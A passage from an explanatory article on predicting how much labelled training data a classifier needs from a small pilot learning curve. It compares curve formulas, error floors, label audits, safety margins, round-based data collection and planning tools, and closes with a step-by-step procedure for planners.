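| 16 curves that get worse before improving | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The broken law and the four-parameter form perform almost equally well on the image tasks, even though one wins far more often than the other. The broken law is the worst of all on the large language models, but the best of the formulas on curves where performance temporarily gets worse.

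The last column shows a different kind of method. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million artificial learning curves, with and without breaks, and trained a neural network to continue them. Given the start of a real curve, the network returns a range of likely continuations. It is as flexible as the broken law, but its training makes strange continuations unlikely unless the data support them, which is probably why it avoids the broken law's worst errors. It was not the best on machine translation, where the four-parameter form had a lower error.

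*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) also shows that the formula that fits best may not extrapolate best, although it studies image generators, not classifiers. Of three formulas, one derived from theory fitted all four datasets best. But when the researchers withheld the larger training sets, it gave the best predictions on only two datasets.

### A break beyond the data

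If the curve changes direction at a training-set size the team has not reached, the pilot may contain no sign of the change, and adding parameters to make the formula more flexible cannot supply the missing information.

Caballero and colleagues largely accept this. They trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs at each training set size, and found a sharp break at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included sizes of at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without random error, the fit still needed points up to the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

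In an online comment, Caballero makes an exception for smooth breaks. If s is large enough, the next break affects the earlier results, though detecting this takes a very large number of repeated runs. The earlier results give no usable warning of a break with a small s.

Suppose a break raises the exponent by 0.3, and the pilot ends at a quarter of the training-set size where the break occurs. According to the formula, the approaching break has reduced the reducible error by 6.5% at the end of the pilot if s = 1, but by only 0.006% if s = 0.2. If the reducible error is 20 points, the reductions are 1.3 points and about a thousandth of a point. Detecting the second would take around a billion test examples. Even the first is easy to miss, because a slightly larger exponent would explain most of it.

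Lee and colleagues built the same limit into their trained network. If an artificial curve was falling at the end of its visible part, they never added another break after that point, because they reasoned that almost anything could happen there. The network therefore failed on a real curve that fell throughout the visible part and then rose. A flat pilot curve is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have reached its error floor or may still be in the slow start.

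The bend towards an error floor is easier to extrapolate because it begins well within the pilot's range of training-set sizes, but a typical test set may be too small to detect it.

### Accuracy scores and data requirements

In most of these tests, a power law that can level off extrapolates better than a straight line. It outranked both lines from every pilot size in the database of Mohr and colleagues, and its error was never higher than the log-log line's on the four sets of curves that Lee and colleagues used. Adding a fourth parameter helps less consistently and depends on having enough data, while the broken law ranges from best to worst.

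These tests all measured the error in predicted performance, not in the estimated data requirement. Johnson and colleagues admit that their measure probably doesn't reflect the practical consequences of a wrong forecast well. Near the 90% target in the worked example, the data estimate changes by about 23% if the predicted error is off by 4%, and by more than half if it is off by 10%.

Jain and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues both tested how well curve shapes estimate the amount of data needed. In the study by Mahmood and colleagues, arctan predicted ImageNet accuracy best but greatly overestimated the data needed. Neither study included MMF, Weibull, the form from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues or the broken law, so the estimate ratios of those four are unknown.

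## How can a planner correct for the error?

A planner can check how much the estimate depends on the error floor by picking several plausible floors, refitting the line to the same five pilot results for each one, and comparing the estimates. No formula can recover the floor itself from a small pilot.

### Refitting with several floors

Once the floor is fixed, the power law with a floor becomes a straight line again, because ln(E - f) = ln b - c ln n. Take a floor of 5%. Subtracting 5 from the measured errors of 34.9%, 28.5%, 23.4%, 19.4% and 16.3% leaves reducible errors of 29.9, 23.5, 18.4, 14.4 and 11.3 points. Their natural logarithms are 3.398, 3.157, 2.912, 2.667 and 2.425, so the slope per doubling is

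(-2 × 3.398 - 3.157 + 2.667 + 2 × 2.425) / 10 = -0.2436

The mean of the logarithms is 2.9118. A target of 90% allows 5 points of reducible error, and ln 5 is 1.6094. Closing the difference of 1.3024 takes 1.3024 / 0.2436 = 5.35 doublings from 400, or about 16,300 examples. The same steps with other floors give:

| Floor | Slope per doubling | Exponent | Doublings from 400 to 90% | Estimate for 90% | Estimate for 88% |
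|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | -0.191 | 0.275 | 4.51 | 9,100 | 4,700 |
| 3% | -0.219 | 0.316 | 4.90 | 12,000 | 5,400 |
| 5% | -0.244 | 0.351 | 5.35 | 16,300 | 6,200 |
| 7% | -0.275 | 0.396 | 6.15 | 28,400 | 7,800 |

Rounding the pilot accuracies to a tenth of a point makes these estimates slightly low. Without rounding, the estimates for 90% are about 9,200, 12,200, 16,600 and 29,100.

The highest estimate of the data needed for 90% accuracy is three times the lowest. For 88% it is only 1.7 times the lowest, so a team that can accept 88% hardly needs to know its error floor. A team that must reach 90% has to narrow the range, but the pilot curve can't do that because error floors of 8% and 10% also fitted the pilot well, and a 10% floor would put 90% accuracy out of reach.

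### What the labels reveal about the floor

A label audit takes little effort and provides outside evidence. If experts recheck a random 300 of the 1,000 test labels and find nine wrong, the estimated share of wrong labels is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%. The floor is then almost certainly above zero, so the team can drop the first row of the table.

The audit gives only a rough minimum for the floor, because overlapping classes and an overly simple classifier also raise it. Even that minimum can be wrong if the labelling mistakes are systematic. For example, if the annotators mark every invoice from one supplier as fraud, the classifier can learn the same mistake and be scored as correct.

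Software can help find wrong labels. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* tests PRTS, a model that predicts patients' outcomes from gene activity, as a label checker. The researchers switched 10% of the labels at random in 47 tasks, then used PRTS to rank the samples by how suspect their labels were. Its average precision was 0.50, compared with 0.45 for a random forest and about 0.10 for a random order. Such a ranking shows which labels to recheck first, but a planner still needs a random sample to estimate how many are wrong.

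Disagreement between annotators can indicate how much the classes overlap. If 70% of annotators would mark a message as spam, the best possible classifier marks it as spam and disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 30% of the time. With two classes, the lowest possible error is therefore the average of min(η, 1 - η) over all examples, where η is the share of annotators who would choose the first class for a given example.

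This estimate is too low when each example has only a few votes. If η is 0.8, the true value is 0.2, but three annotators often all agree by chance, which lowers the average estimate to 0.16. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that the bias is always in this direction and shrinks faster when the classes are well separated. They show that the bias is below 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per image.

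However, the votes must be based on the same information as the original labels. The CIFAR-10 labels were originally the search terms the dataset's creators used to find photographs online. The creators then shrank the photographs, and people removed the ones that looked mislabelled. The later voters had to classify the shrunken images from scratch, which is harder and leads to more disagreement. The lowest possible error estimated from their votes is too high, because a classifier has already achieved a lower one.

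Replacing the votes with a model's probabilities may not help, even if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies. With two equally common classes, a model that gives every example a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it would put the floor at 50%. Ushio and colleagues show that a correction called isotonic calibration can give a sound estimate if the original probabilities rank the examples correctly.

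Most datasets have far fewer than 50 votes per example. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each. With seven emotion classes, the estimated error floor was 26% using one standard method and 39% using another. Allowing for careless annotation lowered the first figure to 20%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of one classifier's error was irreducible. This can rule out a very low floor, but it is too imprecise to set a data budget.

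A classifier's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, though planners sometimes mistake that rate for the highest reachable accuracy. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrates this with simulations. If two annotators each independently choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time, they agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a classifier that always finds the correct label agrees with either of them 80% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites an example from Richie and colleagues in which models reached an F1 of 67% and people 57%.

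A planner can lower the floor by taking each test label from the majority vote of three such annotators. By the same arithmetic, these labels are correct 89.6% of the time, so the floor falls from 20% to 10.4% without any new training examples.

### Aiming above the target

In their 2022 simulation, Mahmood and colleagues corrected for optimistic fits by aiming for a higher score than they needed. They found the smallest margin that would have made every estimate for CIFAR-10 large enough, then applied it to the other datasets. They found a separate margin for each fitted function and number of collection rounds.

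Without a margin, the power law's lowest one-round ratios were between 0.43 and 0.58 on every task except VOC. These are its lowest ratios with a margin, more rounds or both:

| Task | One round, with margin | Five rounds, no margin | Five rounds, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, classification | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet, classification | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| VOC, detection | 6.42 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
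| nuScenes, detection | 2.90 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| BDD100K, segmentation | 2.45 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes, segmentation | 24.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

With one round, the margin worked well for ImageNet and fell slightly short for CIFAR-100. For nuScenes segmentation, every estimate was at least 24.58 times the data needed. Even for the easiest target, the estimate was more than twice the size of the full dataset.

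A margin from one project transfers badly to another because the number of examples needed to gain one more point depends on the slope of the curve. The right margin also depends on the target and the fitted formula. In the worked example, the log-log line needs a margin of 0.4 points for a target of 85%, 1.5 points for 90% and 3.6 points for 94%. The semi-log line needs 10.4 points for 90%, so the team would have to aim for an accuracy of 100.4%. A margin from an earlier project is most trustworthy when the data, classifier and distance to the ceiling are all similar.

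### Collecting in rounds

A team can correct the curve as it goes by buying data in several smaller batches. If the team in the worked example starts with the 9,100 examples its log-log fit predicts, it reaches 88.8% accuracy. Refitting the line to all six results raises the estimate to 12,300. Further rounds of buying and refitting raise it to 13,600, then 14,200 and 14,600. After five rounds, the team has 88% of the data it needs and an accuracy of 89.8%.

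This is close to what Mahmood and colleagues found when they added no margin. The shortfall remains because each new line still has the wrong shape and gives the old, steeper part of the curve as much weight as the new results. After the first purchase, a line through only the two largest sizes, 1,600 and 9,100, immediately gives an estimate of 15,100. The team should give the larger sizes more weight, or refit with several floors after each round.

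Combining five rounds of data collection with a margin worked best. Using the power law, the logarithm or the algebraic root this way led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data needed on every dataset. The simulation was somewhat easier than a real project because each new score came from a curve measured in advance. A real team has to retrain its classifier to get each score, and an unlucky result can distort the next fit.

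Buying data in rounds protects against overestimates only if the first purchase is small enough. If the pilot may still be in the slow start of the learning curve, a planner can keep that purchase small with the step limit that Jain and colleagues used.

### Bracketing the answer

A team that can buy data only once more can fit several formulas to its learning curve and use the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. Mahmood and colleagues tried this with eight formulas. In image classification, the true requirement fell between the bounds more than 80% of the time. The method was sometimes less reliable for segmentation.

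The bounds can be too wide to help. For object detection on nuScenes with a 10% pilot, they contained the true requirement 88% of the time, but they ran from 0.56 to 31 times the true amount, a 55-fold range. In the worked example, the semi-log line gives a lower bound of 3,500 examples, but the MMF curve never reaches 90%, so there is no upper bound.

The 80% is also not a confidence level, because it depends on which functions the researchers happened to include. Adding one extreme function would raise the percentage without improving the estimate.

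### Putting prior beliefs into the curve

*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (Harvey, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single fitted curve with a range of probable ones, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability model for whole curves. At each training size, the model gives a normal distribution for the score, which is narrow near the pilot results and wider further away. The centre of the distribution follows a power law with a ceiling, and the model treats scores as closely related when their training sizes are close on a logarithmic scale.

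The method uses prior beliefs about the ceiling and the width. The prior for the ceiling is uniform between the best pilot result and the highest score experts consider possible. The prior for the width depends on how much room for improvement is left, so a pilot AUC of 0.70 leads to a wider interval than one of 0.95.

Harvey and colleagues fitted the model to five pilot sizes, from 60 to 360 medical images, and predicted the AUC at up to 20,000. For seven tasks, they checked how many of 100 repeated results at each larger size fell inside the 95% interval. These are the results at 20,000 images:

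| Task | With priors | Without priors |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, collapsed lung tissue | 100% | 55% |
| Chest X-ray, fluid around the lungs | 49% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray, abnormal density in the lungs | 100% | 15% |
| Heart ultrasound, four tasks | 100% | 100% |

The priors clearly helped on the chest X-rays, but the intervals were not well calibrated. A 95% interval should contain about 95% of the results. Most of these contained more, so they were too wide, and one contained far less, so it was much too narrow. The 80% intervals contained almost none of the results for fluid around the lungs at 20,000 images. The repeats for each task test the same forecast, so the table provides evidence closer to that of seven independent trials than 700.

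One cause may be that the method picks the most probable ceiling before it calculates the interval. The interval then accounts for scatter around the curve with that ceiling, but not for the other ceilings that fit the pilot. The choice of central curve also matters. When Harvey and colleagues used an arctan curve, the interval for abnormal density contained none of the results at the three sizes they tested.

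To plan a dataset, the team would find the sizes at which the interval's edges cross the target. If the lower edge never crosses it, the data requirement has no upper limit. Harvey and colleagues did not test the method this way.

Prior beliefs can also come from earlier datasets. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* presents a planning tool that fits a power law to pilots of 30 people, using typical curve parameters learned from other patient groups. On 64 new tasks, the tool's average error in predicting the full study's performance was 0.18, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ordinary least squares had an error of 0.26, hardly better than the 0.27 error from assuming that the full study would do no better than the pilot. The tool's 80% intervals contained 75% of the results. For a yes-or-no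 outcome, an error of 0.18 on this scale equals 0.09 in AUC, which is still too large for a precise data estimate.

Before forecasting, the tool compares the pilot score with scores on shuffled labels to check whether the outcome is predictable at all. It found a signal in 16 of 20 real tasks and in 1 of 40 tasks with shuffled labels.

### Does the early slope predict the plateau?

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that the slope of a chest X-ray learning curve with only 50 labelled cases accurately forecasts its final plateau. If this holds, a planner could estimate the plateau from a small pilot.

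One study trained a simple classifier on top of each of four networks that had been pretrained on images and were left unchanged. It used 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five negative cases for each positive one, and repeated every run ten times. Across conditions and networks, learning curves with steeper early slopes tended to have higher final AUCs.

The formula they fitted shows why this is not enough. If the AUC is A(n) = α - β n^(-γ), the slope is A'(n) = βγ n^(-γ-1), which does not contain the plateau α. Rearranging gives

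α = A(n) + n A'(n) / γ

The curve's height and slope at one point determine its plateau only if the exponent γ is known. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 at 50 cases and is rising by 0.001 per case. The plateau is 0.85 if γ is 1, 0.90 if γ is 0.5 and 1.00 if γ is 0.25. Only the curve with γ = 0.25 reaches a target of 0.90, at about 800 cases.

The correlation is real, but it probably just reflects the tendency of classifiers that are good at 50 cases to stay ahead. All the curves start near 0.5, so a steep early rise means that the classifier is already good at 50 cases. The "plateau" in the comparison is the AUC on all the available data, where some curves may still have been rising.

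Another problem is that the fitted plateau could not go below 0.8. Of the 82 final AUCs, 36 were below that limit, so the fit must be wrong for any of those curves that had already levelled off.

The early fits can also mislead a team choosing between networks. For collapsed lung tissue, XraySigLIP had the over-optimistic estimate of 67 cases and XrayCLIP had an estimate of 7,071, so a team relying on the early curves would have chosen XraySigLIP. On the full data, however, XrayCLIP reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for XraySigLIP.

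### Two planning tools from 2026

The R package pmsims, which Shamsutdinova and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses simulation to plan clinical prediction models. The user specifies the patients, the model, the performance measure and the performance expected with a very large sample. The package adjusts its artificial patients until the model reaches that level on large samples. It then searches for the smallest training set at which 80% of the simulated models perform within an acceptable distance of that level.

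This accounts for the variation between random training samples, which an average learning curve ignores. But the user has to supply the ceiling, which a small pilot cannot provide. If the user expects an AUC of 0.82 and accepts 0.80, the package will return a sample size even if the real limit is 0.79. Learning from a user's pilot data is still planned as future work. Until then, a planner can run the package with several ceilings, as in the floor check above.

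The other inputs matter too. In three case studies, Shamsutdinova and colleagues estimated how many patients a logistic regression needed to keep its predicted risks from being too extreme. The pmsims package gave 3,510, 4,198 and 1,439, while an earlier package, samplesizedev, gave 940, 5,047 and 1,857 for the same criterion.

ALDA, from *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (August 2026), starts from a pilot and fits a curve with a ceiling to each of several active learning methods. It rejects any method whose ceiling is below the target. For the rest, it estimates how many labels are needed and how much that number changes if the target moves up or down by five points. When several methods need about the same number of labels, it recommends the one whose estimate changes least.

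A planner can usefully copy the sensitivity figure, which shows how much the estimate changes with the target accuracy. For brain tumour scans, the recommended method needed an estimated 895 labels to reach 95% accuracy, but moving the target within the five-point band changed the estimate by 1,630 labels. In the worked example, with a 5% error floor, the estimate rises from 9,700 examples for 89% accuracy to 16,300 for 90% and 30,700 for 91%.

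ALDA's ceiling estimates are much less reliable. For skin lesions, a pilot of 30% of the data gave an estimated ceiling of 100% for six of the nine methods, but they reached only about 75% with all the labels. Another method, ProbCover, reached 68.7% despite an estimated ceiling of 54.7%. ALDA correctly rejected ProbCover for a target of 70%, but would have wrongly rejected it for a target of 65%.

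### A procedure for planners

These steps combine the remedies that have some evidence behind them with the checks from the worked example.

1. Measure the pilot curve and calculate the gain from each doubling. If the gains are still growing, buy enough data for one or two more doublings and measure again before estimating anything.
2. Recheck a random sample of test labels. Use the result as a rough minimum for the floor, and correct the mistakes.
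3. Refit the curve with several floors, from that minimum up to the highest value that still fits the pilot. Repeat the calculation with the target one point higher and one point lower.
4. If more than one round is possible, start with the lowest of these estimates. In the worked example, with a minimum floor of 3%, that is 12,000 examples. Put some of the new examples in the test set, because the floor is hard to see with only 1,000.
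5. Retrain, give the larger sizes more weight, refit and drop the floors that no longer fit. Plan for up to five rounds.
6. If only one round is possible, compare the cost of extra labels with the cost of missing the target. Going from 16,300 to 28,400 examples costs 12,100 labels. If there is a 20% chance that the larger set succeeds where the smaller one fails, it is worth buying when a miss would cost more than about 60,000 labels.

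The team should stop adding data when most of the error floors that still fit the learning curve make the target unreachable, or when the next doubling would cost more than its predicted gain is worth. In the worked example, doubling the training set from 16,600 examples would add only 1.1 points.

By then, improving the labels often costs less than collecting more examples. If wrong test labels account for two percentage points of the 5% error floor, correcting them lowers the number of training examples needed for 90% accuracy from 16,600 to about 6,400, assuming the rest of the curve stays the same. Rechecking the test set takes 1,000 labels. If annotators disagree because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions or a majority vote may help more than new examples.

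The training error helps show when the classifier is the problem. It usually rises as the training set grows, so if it already exceeds the target error, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help. The team should then try a larger or better pretrained model. In the chest X-ray study, Nechaev and colleagues trained on all available examples of lung masses and got an AUC of 0.71 with a network pretrained on everyday photographs. With XraySigLIP, pretrained on X-rays and their written reports, they got 0.96. If people cannot do better from the same inputs either, the team needs new information about each example, or a lower target.
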